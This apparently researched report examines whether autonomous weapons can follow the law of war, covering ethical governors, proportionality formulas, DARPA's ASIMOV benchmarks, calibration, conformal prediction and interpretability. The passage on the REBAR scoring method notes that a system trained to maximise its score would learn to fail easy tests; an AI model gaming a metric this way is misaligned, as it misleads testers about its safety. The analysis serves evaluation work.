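
In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, with US Army funding, built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that kept a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the weapons and the software that proposes attacks, and it can block an attack.

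The governor first checks a list of prohibitions, each written as a logical formula. One of them is "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". If this is true, the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule it applied. If no prohibition applies, it checks whether the drone's orders require the attack, since the drone may not attack otherwise. Finally, it tries different combinations of weapon and release position, discards those that would break a prohibition, and looks for the one that would do the least harm. A table sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity, allowing only low damage at the second level but up to high damage at the fifth.

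Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. In another, the target was a convoy near a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings, though the people in the taxi might have died.

These demonstrations show that software can apply rules consistently once it has the facts as true-or-false statements. But the team openly assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately, and the weapon statistics and the damage table were hypothetical. The landmark rule is also cruder than the law, because it would protect a mortar crew firing from among the graves even where the law might allow an army to attack them. When asked whether the Pentagon intended to use the design, Arkin told the science writer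 Paul Hyman that researchers in his position never really know.

### A formula for proportionality

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, start from NATO's targeting procedure and turn its legal checks into formulas. Their design has two parts. One part, which may use machine learning, recognises objects, predicts the results of each possible attack and scores those results for military advantage and civilian welfare. The other applies explicit legal tests to the scores, so that a reviewer can read them. Because the results are uncertain, the tests use expected scores:

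expected score of an attack = sum over possible results of (probability of the result × its score)

As they explain it in words, an attack is unlawful if the ratio of expected harm to expected advantage is above a coefficient, p. Suppose each howitzer counts as one unit of advantage. The munition's attack on the area with 10 howitzers then has a ratio of 3.2/9.5 ≈ 0.34 deaths per howitzer. If two of the 200 vehicles were howitzers, the attack would destroy 1.9 of them on average and kill about 1.7 civilians, a ratio of about 0.9. Setting p at 0.5 would allow the first attack and forbid the second. The calculation is simple once somebody has chosen p and decided that all howitzers are worth the same, but the law does neither. Zurek and colleagues point out that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is much less clear how to compare destroying a museum full of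 art with destroying a hotel where civilians are staying.

Their printed formula also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. An attack passes if

expected military advantage ≤ p × expected civilian score

where the civilian score rises as harm falls. More harm makes an attack more likely to fail, as it should. But so does more military advantage, which is the reverse of the legal rule and of their own explanation. With p = 1 and a civilian score of 5, an attack with an advantage of 2 passes and one with an advantage of 8 fails. This is probably a slip and would be easy to correct, but a weapon would apply the formula and not the explanation. At least the error is visible. If a neural network had learned the same mistake, there would be no line for a reviewer to check.

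Zurek and colleagues assume that the system can filter out unlawful targets, and say the main difficulty is scoring advantage and harm rather than balancing them. The scores could come from a formula or from a model trained on results that people have rated. If they come from a trained model, the legal test is transparent but depends on scores from a network that may not be.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) has the same aim. It proposes turning rules of engagement and the commander's intent into clauses that software executes after a legal officer has reviewed them. Its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

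### ASIMOV measures behaviour instead

DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. It doesn't build weapons or write their algorithms. When DARPA (2024) announced the programme's seven contractors, its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The standard is "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel, and following the commander's intent is a key part of it. A good score would therefore not mean that a system complies with the law.

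*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that a simulation can record. The DARPA-funded team, which includes staff of Kitware, one of the contractors, then tested a simulated drone that searches for military equipment such as a mobile radar, using 215 configurations of the scene. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier configurations.

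This is unsurprising given the drone's rules. Before engaging a target, the drone had to detect it with enough confidence, see it from several viewpoints and give it the same label in consecutive frames. None of the conditions Diller and colleagues list concerns bystanders. They conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilian bystanders are likely. A legal reviewer could adopt that conclusion almost word for word as a restriction on use.

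Their scoring method has a proxy problem of its own. It produces two numbers, the share of tests a system passed and a score based on the difficulty of those tests. Within a run, the score depends on the easiest test passed, so failing that test can raise it. In their worked example, a system passes every test in one run and fails the easiest in the next. Its average score is 40, but it would have been 30 if the system had passed every test both times. The pass rate drops to 83%, so anyone who looks at both numbers can see the failure. Training a system to maximise the score alone would teach it to fail easy tests.

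*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), from the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, addresses how to combine several ethical measures when a simulation has too many scenarios for people to judge. It assumes that good measures already exist and gives more weight to those that vary more across scenarios. If casualties are high in every scenario, for instance, they get less weight because they do little to distinguish the options. This is a sensible way to find informative measures, but using it to decide how much each one matters would be alarming. Akay and colleagues rely on commanders to build each measure's importance into its scale beforehand and to choose the final course of action.

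### Whether specification comes first

Specification arguably has to come before every other line of research, because a proof that the munition strikes only howitzers would not show that a particular howitzer was a lawful target. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* starts its questions for designers with what "safety" should mean in a given application. It adds that formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets a requirement, often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical form. Whether a bus is in military use is one such property.

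This argument is right about proofs but weaker for tests. Diller and colleagues found the drone's fault by measuring the drone against a standard that its own rules didn't contain. A military lawyer could do the same without a formula by watching 500 simulated strikes and marking the ones that look unlawful, since people can often recognise a bad strike more easily than they can define one. Planners can also foresee a fault in a weapon's objective and work around it, for example by keeping that drone away from towns. And a clear specification leaves other problems unsolved, since the landmine detectors that did badly in the United States had a clear task.

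### Narrow targets and restricted use

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that nobody has to give a weapon the hard decisions. For example, a munition that strikes only howitzers can avoid hitting a bus without being able to identify civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define these weapons too broadly and ignore important aspects of how people develop and deploy them.

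*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) suggests using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or having commanders judge proportionality before a targeted strike. It also suggests a "price tag", an acceptable amount of collateral damage set in advance for each type of military hardware. It argues that these methods would let autonomous weapons perform most key tasks in conventional warfare.

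The first two suggestions avoid the problem of encoding proportionality, provided that the intelligence is good. The price tag is much like Zurek and colleagues' coefficient, set separately for each type of target. If the tag on a howitzer were half a civilian life, the munition would hold its fire whenever it detected a civilian within lethal range. With the earlier figures and a camera that never missed a bystander, it would strike 7.6 howitzers on average instead of 9.5, and would avoid 1.9 of the 3.2 expected civilian deaths. The other 1.3 deaths would still occur, because those people are inside vehicles that the munition misidentifies as howitzers. A fixed value also can't reflect how much a howitzer matters on a particular day.

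Restricting a weapon to objects that are military by nature avoids the problem of the bus, but also rules out targets such as civilian trucks that carry shells to the front. The restriction was in the December 2025 rolling text but had been removed by the July 2026 draft, and the ICRC asked states to put it back.

A restriction on target profiles would work best for weapons like the Harpy, whose designers wrote the profile. In a learned weapon, the profile is whatever the network responds to. The restriction would govern only the label that engineers choose, and someone would still have to find out what else the network responds to, such as cranes.

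## Can a weapon tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A learned weapon will always make some mistakes, but it would do less harm if it held its fire on objects it was likely to misidentify, which engineers call abstention. Abstention requires a number, available before the strike, that tends to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. The obvious candidate is the model's own confidence score, and researchers in uncertainty estimation study how reliable that score is and how to improve on it.

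### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, 80 should be correct. Suppose testers take 1,000 vehicles that the model labelled as howitzers and group them by score:

| Score for "howitzer" | Vehicles | Actual howitzers | Gap |
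|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.95 | 600 | 510 (85%) | 0.10 |
| about 0.75 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 0.05 |
| about 0.55 | 100 | 55 (55%) | 0 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each gap by its share of the vehicles:

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.075

With a threshold of 0.8, the munition would strike only the 600 vehicles in the top row. A planner who trusted the scores would expect 30 wrong strikes, but there would be 90. The scores are least accurate for the vehicles the weapon would strike, which the average of 0.075 does not show.

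Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks tended to be overconfident in this way, although smaller, earlier networks had often been well calibrated. The loss function helps explain why. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores up. For example, raising the right label's score, p, from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss, −ln(p), from 0.105 to 0.01.

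Their remedy, temperature scaling, is simple. Before a network produces scores, it computes a total for each label. Engineers divide all the totals by one number, T, chosen so that the scores fit a held-out set of labelled images. With two labels and T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. This gives the planner a more accurate forecast, though the munition gets no better at telling howitzers from cranes because the vehicles stay in the same order.

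Because of the base-rate effect, a score that is calibrated in one area may be wrong in another. Suppose 0.9 really does mean 90% where 10 of 200 vehicles are howitzers. In an area with only two howitzers, if the vehicles otherwise look the same, Bayes' rule changes the odds from 9 to

9 × (2/198) / (10/190) ≈ 1.7

which is a probability of about 63%. A planner with a rough count of the howitzers can make this correction, but the munition can't make it from the picture alone.

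### Disagreement and unfamiliarity

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks' scores tend to agree on vehicles like those in the training pictures and may differ on others. If five networks score an unusual vehicle at 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.64 and the munition holds its fire, although it would have struck if it had relied on any one of the three highest-scoring networks. CSET warns that all the networks may also give the same wrong answer. If the training pictures contained no cranes, all five may have learned to give a high score to anything with a long tube on a tracked chassis, including a crane.

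Bayesian methods give each weight in a neural network a range of plausible values instead of a single one, then combine the predictions of the many networks those ranges allow. CSET notes that nobody can do this calculation exactly for a modern neural network, and that approximations lose the mathematical guarantee. One approximation that takes little computation, called dropout, runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and treats the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty.

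A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks whether an image resembles any of the training data. It can compare the numbers the network computes partway through an image with those for the training images, and raise an alarm if even the closest match is far away. Engineers can't simply add a "none of the above" label instead because, as CSET explains, they don't have pictures of everything it would have to cover. Testers can set the distance that triggers an alarm so that only 1% of familiar vehicles cause one. But they can't know what share of unfamiliar objects will cause none, because that depends on objects nobody has photographed, and this is the share that matters to people near the munition. A detector may also miss the crane for the same reason the model does, if the network computes nearly the same numbers for a crane as for a howitzer.

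With any of these methods, somebody still has to choose the threshold at which the weapon abstains. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the share of howitzers that the munition strikes from 95% to 80%, and the share of other vehicles from 1% to 0.2%. In the usual area of 10 howitzers and 190 other vehicles, it would then strike 8 howitzers on average, 1.5 fewer than before, and about 0.4 other vehicles. Expected civilian deaths would fall from 3.2 to about 1.9.

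### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version.

Testers begin with labelled images that the model didn't train on, say 999 of them. For each image they compute 1 minus the model's score for the right label, which we can call the misfit. A howitzer that the model scored 0.97 for "howitzer" has a misfit of 0.03, and a tractor that it scored 0.1 for "tractor" has a misfit of 0.9. The testers sort the misfits from smallest to largest. If n is the number of images and α is the error rate they are willing to accept, here 1%, they pick out the misfit at position

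(n + 1)(1 − α) = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

rounding up if necessary. Suppose the 990th smallest misfit is 0.85. For a new vehicle, the software keeps every label whose misfit would be 0.85 or less, meaning every label with a score of at least 0.15. Scores of 0.80 for "howitzer", 0.17 for "crane" and 0.03 for "truck" therefore produce the set {howitzer, crane}. A cautious designer would let the munition strike only when the set contains "howitzer" and nothing else.

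The guarantee comes from ranking the misfits. If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the 999, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. In 990 of those places, it is no larger than the threshold, so the set includes the right label at least 99% of the time on average. This holds for any network, although a bad one produces sets too large to be useful.

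"On average" also covers the choice of calibration images, so the long-run error rate for any one set of 999 will usually be between 0.5% and 1.6%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 text, adds that with too few images the method returns every possible label. At a 1% target, that happens with fewer than 99 images, and the cautious munition would never fire.

For the planner, the guarantee means that, on average, at most two of 200 vehicles will have a set that omits the right label, so at most two strikes will be wrong. The munition made 1.9 wrong strikes without the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 99% of strikes will be right. If two strikes are wrong and ten are right, one in six is wrong.

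The 99% guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of vehicle separately. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine sets that are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. Such sets are still right 90% of the time overall. Suppose nine of the 999 calibration images show cranes, and those nine have the largest misfits. They fill places 991 to 999, just beyond the threshold, so the software leaves "crane" out of the set for all nine. The munition might then strike almost every crane it meets even though the guarantee holds, and the same could happen with ambulances.

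Testers can deal with this by calculating a separate threshold for each kind of vehicle. For a 1% target, they would then need at least 99 pictures of ambulances, because with fewer, "ambulance" would appear in every set and the munition would never strike anything. This minimum is reasonable, since an army with only 20 pictures of ambulances has little basis for saying that its weapon mistakes fewer than one in a hundred ambulances for howitzers.

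### What happens to the guarantee in a new theatre

In a new theatre, the new vehicle's misfit is no longer equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. If desert dust pushed the misfits of one vehicle in twenty above 0.85, the sets would omit the right label 5% of the time, which could lead to ten wrong strikes among 200 vehicles. A change in the mix of vehicles would be enough to cause such errors. If a fifth of the vehicles were cranes of the troublesome kind, the sets would omit the right label about a fifth of the time, even if every crane looked exactly as it did in the calibration images.

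*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports both kinds of failure. The guarantee held for familiar test images but failed for images from a different setting, and also when the researchers changed only the proportions of the labels. The paper suggests collecting new calibration images for each setting. For the munition, someone would have to photograph 999 vehicles in the new theatre and verify what each one was.

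Other researchers have tried to make the guarantee hold under a shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated several methods on 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs and tested them on damaged versions of the other 49,000. The standard method failed throughout. Versions that allow for a shift did better, but their users must decide beforehand how large a shift to allow for, and all the versions got worse as the damage increased. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the classifier to provisionally label images from the new setting. This reduced the loss of coverage in tests on small standard image collections.

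Both repairs produce larger sets, so a munition that fires only on a set with one label will abstain more often. The attacker will then fail to strike some howitzers, but the law arguably favors placing the burden of uncertainty on the attacker.

### Calibration when conditions change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They damaged photographs in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. On ImageNet, the median calibration error across the damaged versions was 0.10 for an ordinary network, 0.07 after temperature scaling, 0.04 with dropout and 0.03 for an ensemble of ten networks. Every method got worse as the damage increased, and good calibration on undamaged images did not reliably mean good calibration on damaged ones.

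Newer models are better calibrated under shift in some tests. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with mostly real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a huge, general collection of data) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of them were the best calibrated. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, so a planner may have to choose which of the two to favour. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models had lower calibration error on a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs than on the original test set, while older models had higher error. Calibration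 error can fall like this when a model is slightly underconfident on the original test set, because its scores fit better once its accuracy drops.

The results for images taken from above, which is how a munition sees vehicles, are much worse. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, which they covered with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. Average accuracy on four classification tasks fell as follows:

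| Damage | None | Level 3 of 5 | Level 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

The fall in accuracy is unsurprising, since nobody could identify much through full cloud, but the models' confidence scores didn't fall as far. The average calibration error was below 0.04 on clean pictures, and above 0.2 for all but one model at the third level of cloud. Models trained on satellite and aerial imagery were more overconfident on damaged pictures than models trained on ordinary photographs.

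Temperature scaling and ensembles couldn't make up for the damage to the pictures, and a more elaborate Bayesian method halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Lehmann and colleagues also found that abstaining when scores were low couldn't prevent the errors models made when scores were high. Their ensembles differed only in the final layer, while Ovadia and colleagues trained ten whole networks, which may be why ensembles helped less here. The damage was also artificial. Even so, it matters for procurement that the models' ranking by calibration on clean pictures was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud.

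### Confident mistakes about unfamiliar objects

The main objection to relying on any of this is that a model can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data. Take a simple model whose total for "howitzer" is the length of the longest tube in metres, minus four. A howitzer with a six-metre barrel gets a total of 2, which the usual formula converts to a score of 0.88. A drilling rig with a ten-metre mast gets a total of 6 and a score of 0.998. The mast's extra length makes the rig less like the training pictures than any howitzer was, and it also raises the rig's score.

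Real networks make this kind of mistake. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then gave them images from an unrelated collection. Most of the methods they tested still produced high confidence scores. In another test, they trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and then mixed in sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions that scored 0.9 or more were correct.

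People also misidentify things with complete confidence, and testers can collect likely lookalikes, such as cranes, drilling rigs and fire engines, and measure how often the model gives them high scores. CSET stresses the danger of unknown unknowns, but it also says that methods designed to improve uncertainty estimates succeed in most settings. However, the lookalike test covers only objects that somebody thought of. A low score is therefore a good reason to hold fire, but a high score is a good reason to strike only if someone has grounds to think that the area contains nothing very unlike the test data.

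### Can a number express legal doubt?

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one (Article 50(1)). The attacker must also presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action if there is doubt about whether it is (Article 52(3)).

Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. In the Galić judgment, the court asked whether it was reasonable, given that information, to believe that the person was a combatant. Until 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law required attackers to presume civilian status when in doubt.

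A calibrated score can show how much doubt there is about a target. On the road where 60% of the buses were carrying troops but all looked alike, a calibrated model gives each bus 0.6, and the presumption then protects all of them. If an overconfident model gave some of the buses 0.95, the munition would strike those buses even though they were just as likely as the others to be civilian.

It is harder to show from a high score that there is no doubt. Suppose 99% of the vehicles on a road are military. Software that gave every vehicle a 0.99 probability of being military, without examining the picture, would be perfectly calibrated, because calibration constrains confidence only on average, as Lehmann and colleagues point out. Yet an attacker who relied on that score would have done nothing to meet the Article 57 duty to verify the target. The score also reflects only what the camera recorded.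 If an observer reports by radio that children have boarded a bus, there is doubt about that bus whatever its score.

A threshold can therefore work as a minimum. The weapon must not strike unless the threshold is met, and even then the people responsible have to consider whatever else they know. Article 52(3) may not be the relevant rule for a howitzer, because it concerns how an ordinarily civilian object is being used, while the model's usual mistake is about what the object is. The duty to verify covers mistakes about both.

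If nobody else chooses the threshold, an engineer will, perhaps just by setting the penalty for a wrong strike. The state would do better to set it during legal review, for each type of target, and to let commanders raise it but not lower it. A state that recognises only substantial doubt would presumably choose a lower threshold than other states. Reviewers should specify a probability instead of a score. A 90% probability corresponds to a score of 0.9 where there are ten howitzers among 200 vehicles, but about 0.98 where there are two, so somebody has to convert the probability to a score for each area.

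### After the weapon abstains

Holding fire is usually a safe default for a loitering munition, which can move on to the next vehicle. It isn't safe for a ship's missile interceptor, because an incoming missile may then hit the crew. Its designers may reasonably accept more doubt about an object approaching at twice the speed of sound, since few civilian objects do that.

A munition with a working radio link can refer a doubtful vehicle identification to a person. That person will receive the hardest pictures, often with little time to judge them, and may need other information, such as a report from someone on the ground.

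The munition could also circle back and look again, but this can undo the benefit of abstaining. If each look had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing the threshold, ten looks would have a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

and the average number of wrong strikes among 190 vehicles would rise from 1.9 to about 18. Repeated looks at one vehicle aren't really independent, so the true rise would be smaller. Engineers can avoid the problem by combining all the looks into one score, or by requiring several to agree, and reviewers should check which rule the weapon follows. A munition that keeps abstaining will eventually run out of fuel, so its planners also have to choose somewhere for it to come down.

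## Can explanations of a model serve as evidence in a legal review?

Test results show how often the howitzer model is right, but not why. The reason matters to a reviewer because it affects where the results will hold. A model that responds to the gun should work wherever the gun is visible, while one that responds to churned mud may fail on a paved road. Interpretability research, also called explainable AI, has produced several ways to find out what a network responds to. A reviewer who receives such an explanation needs to know whether it is true and what it implies about the weapon's future behaviour.

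### What a reviewer might be shown

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affect a model's score for a label such as "howitzer". In the simplest version, software works out how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients adds up each pixel's effect as the picture fades in from a blank one. A heat map supports a claim about a single picture, roughly that changing the coloured area would change the score more than changing the rest.

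Feature-attribution scores divide the credit among parts of the picture. The best-known kind, Shapley values, comes from game theory. Software removes the parts in every combination and gives each part its average contribution. Suppose the parts are a howitzer and the ruts it has left in the snow, and engineers can cover either with plain snow. Two models compute these totals for "howitzer", with the resulting scores in brackets:

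| What the picture shows | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 (0.02) | −4 (0.02) |
| Howitzer, no ruts | 0 (0.50) | −2 (0.12) |
| Ruts, no howitzer | 2 (0.88) | 0 (0.50) |
| Both | 5 (0.99) | 5 (0.99) |

In model C, the howitzer adds 4 to the total without ruts and 3 with them, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The ruts add 6 without a howitzer and 5 with one, so theirs is 5.5. Model D has the same Shapley values, but the howitzer adds 2 without ruts and 5 with them, and the ruts add 4 without a howitzer and 7 with one. With a threshold of 0.8, ruts alone would be enough for model C to strike something that isn't a howitzer, but not for model D. The Shapley values support a claim about average importance, but a planner would learn more from the four scores used to calculate them.

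A concept test checks whether a model relies on a particular concept, such as ruts in snow, across many pictures. In the version that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, engineers run pictures of snow with and without ruts through the model and record the numbers it computes at an intermediate layer. They find the direction in which those numbers differ between the two sets, then check whether shifting a howitzer picture's numbers slightly in that direction raises its "howitzer" score. If it does for nine howitzer pictures in ten, the model probably treats ruts as a sign of a howitzer. However, engineers can only test for concepts they have already thought of.

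A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that engineers fit to the network's outputs. A reviewer can read the tree and work out what it would do with a crane. But Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, stresses that surrogates are approximations, and cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding". A tree that agrees with the howitzer network on 98% of 200 vehicles disagrees with it on four, and those four could include both of the wrong strikes the reviewer most wants to know about.

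The most ambitious approach is to analyse the network's internal parts. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI examined an image classifier and found a unit that responded to cars. It drew on earlier units for windows and wheels, and responded most strongly when the windows were above the wheels. If engineers had such an account of the whole howitzer network, they could predict its response to a crane without a picture of one. But the same classifier contained a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so it can be hard to predict a network's behaviour from an account of one part.

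### Do the explanations describe the model?

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from last to first, until nothing the classifiers had learned was left. The simplest heat maps used to explain the classifiers changed, as did those from GradCAM. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers were randomized. When integrated gradients was applied to a picture of a bird, the bird was still recognizable in the map after several layers had been randomized, but the map differed from the original in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

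In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had determined the label. The maps from Guided BackProp looked much like the output of an edge detector, which is software that marks sharp outlines without using a trained model. Ruts in snow have sharp edges, so such a map might highlight them even if the howitzer model did not use them.

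*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the pictures and the task, so failing the first test doesn't settle whether a method works. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew where the map should point. Guided backpropagation and the simplest method both passed. A reviewer could ask for a similar check, in which engineers train a copy of the howitzer model to respond to a mark painted on the pictures, then see whether the map highlights the mark. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the two original tests to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them and so are closer to what a munition would use.

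*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. It applies to methods that meet two conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for this picture and its output for a baseline, such as a blank picture (in the table, 3.5 and 5.5 add up to 9). The method must also treat features separately when the model does. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. For any attribution and any behaviour near a given picture, some moderately flexible network has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether changing a feature would change the output.

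The theorem covers all possible networks, and attributions might be more reliable for trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on standard datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which features mattered. On images, so were the three simpler methods they tried. They treated single pixels as features, so the result may understate how well a method works when it scores something as large as a rut. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs, as engineers do when they cover the ruts.

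### Work on network internals since 2025

Most recent research on network internals concerns language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal features for "Texas" that led to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement is important evidence because it shows that the features affected the answer rather than merely accompanying it. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

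The same month, a team at Google DeepMind reported a test of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features that people can often name. A detector of harmful requests that used those features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than a much simpler detector, a weighted sum of the raw internal numbers. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

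A howitzer recogniser is far smaller than a language model, which should make it easier to analyse. But new test cases may be harder to produce, because a tester may need access to a real howitzer to get a new picture of one, whereas researchers can write a new sentence about Dallas in seconds and know the right answer. Even a successful trace would explain only how the network responded to the pictures examined. To apply that explanation to desert use, a reviewer would also need evidence that the network relies on the same internal parts there.

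### DARPA's programme and its users

DARPA ran a four-year programme on explainable AI from 2017, and Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) later reviewed what had succeeded and failed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed questions that a user should be able to answer about a system, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" A legal reviewer would want the same answers, but the programme was meant for end users. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these users should be able to understand the system and trust it appropriately.

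One of its teams paired people with AI helpers in a version of the computer game StarCraft II. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that participants began with "impressively wrong" ideas about the AI. Explanations made those ideas more accurate and improved the joint performance of person and AI, and the team found no significant improvement without them. Participants used the AI without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Elsewhere in the programme, explanations tended to help most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and could hurt performance when they took too much effort to interpret.

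These experiments measured whether people worked better with a system, not whether an explanation would support a claim in a legal review. User surveys are even worse evidence. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations are correct. A heat map may therefore reassure a reviewer even if it is wrong.

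### Ruts in the snow

Suppose that in the munition's winter trials, the model recognises 95% of howitzers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for them. An engineer makes heat maps for fifty of the howitzer pictures, and in most of them the brightest area is the ruts behind the gun. The photographers had taken the howitzer pictures just after the guns drove into position, while most of the other vehicles had stood on cleared ground.

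The map may be wrong, so the testers edit the pictures, painting out ruts behind some vehicles and adding them behind others. They check a sample of the results against real photographs, because a clumsy edit could itself confuse the model. They find these rates:

| | With ruts | Without ruts |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzers flagged | 98% | 38% |
| Other vehicles flagged | 20% | 0.2% |

In the original trials, 95% of the howitzers and 4% of the other vehicles had ruts, which produced the averages of 95% and 1%. Suppose it snows overnight in the usual area. The 10 howitzers stay where they are, and the 190 other vehicles drive about in the morning. On average the munitions would strike 0.38 × 10 = 3.8 howitzers and 0.2 × 190 = 38 other vehicles. Under the earlier assumptions about who is in or near the vehicles, about 26 civilians would die, while a planner would expect 3.2 from the trials. In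 summer, with no snow, the munitions would still strike 3.8 howitzers but only about 0.4 other vehicles, and about one civilian would die.

A reviewer could use this forecast to set a restriction, such as no launches where civilians have driven through fresh snow, or could send the model back for retraining. The forecast comes entirely from the second table. The heat map gave the testers a reason to edit the ruts, when they might otherwise have edited the sky.

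Radar target recognisers have had a real fault of this kind for two decades. The standard test collection, MSTAR, has radar images of ten military vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts that studies in 2004 and 2005 showed several recognisers scored well by using the ground around the vehicles, which was identical in the training and test images. A 2018 heat-map study found that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles.

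*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used Shapley values to estimate how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground each contributed to the outputs of eight networks. The ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest ground share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have picked it. The shares depend somewhat on what the researchers put in place of a region when they removed it from the image.

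Shaya used a simpler method, training new networks on images with part of the scene blanked out. With the vehicle removed, a network still named it correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground alone is therefore often enough to identify the vehicle, but this doesn't show that a network trained on whole images uses it. Testing networks in different scenes gives better evidence of that. On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network trained on whole images from two simple scenes was right only 22.8% of the time in three cluttered ones. A network trained with everything but the vehicle blanked out was right 30.8% of the time.

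### Finding a fault and ruling one out

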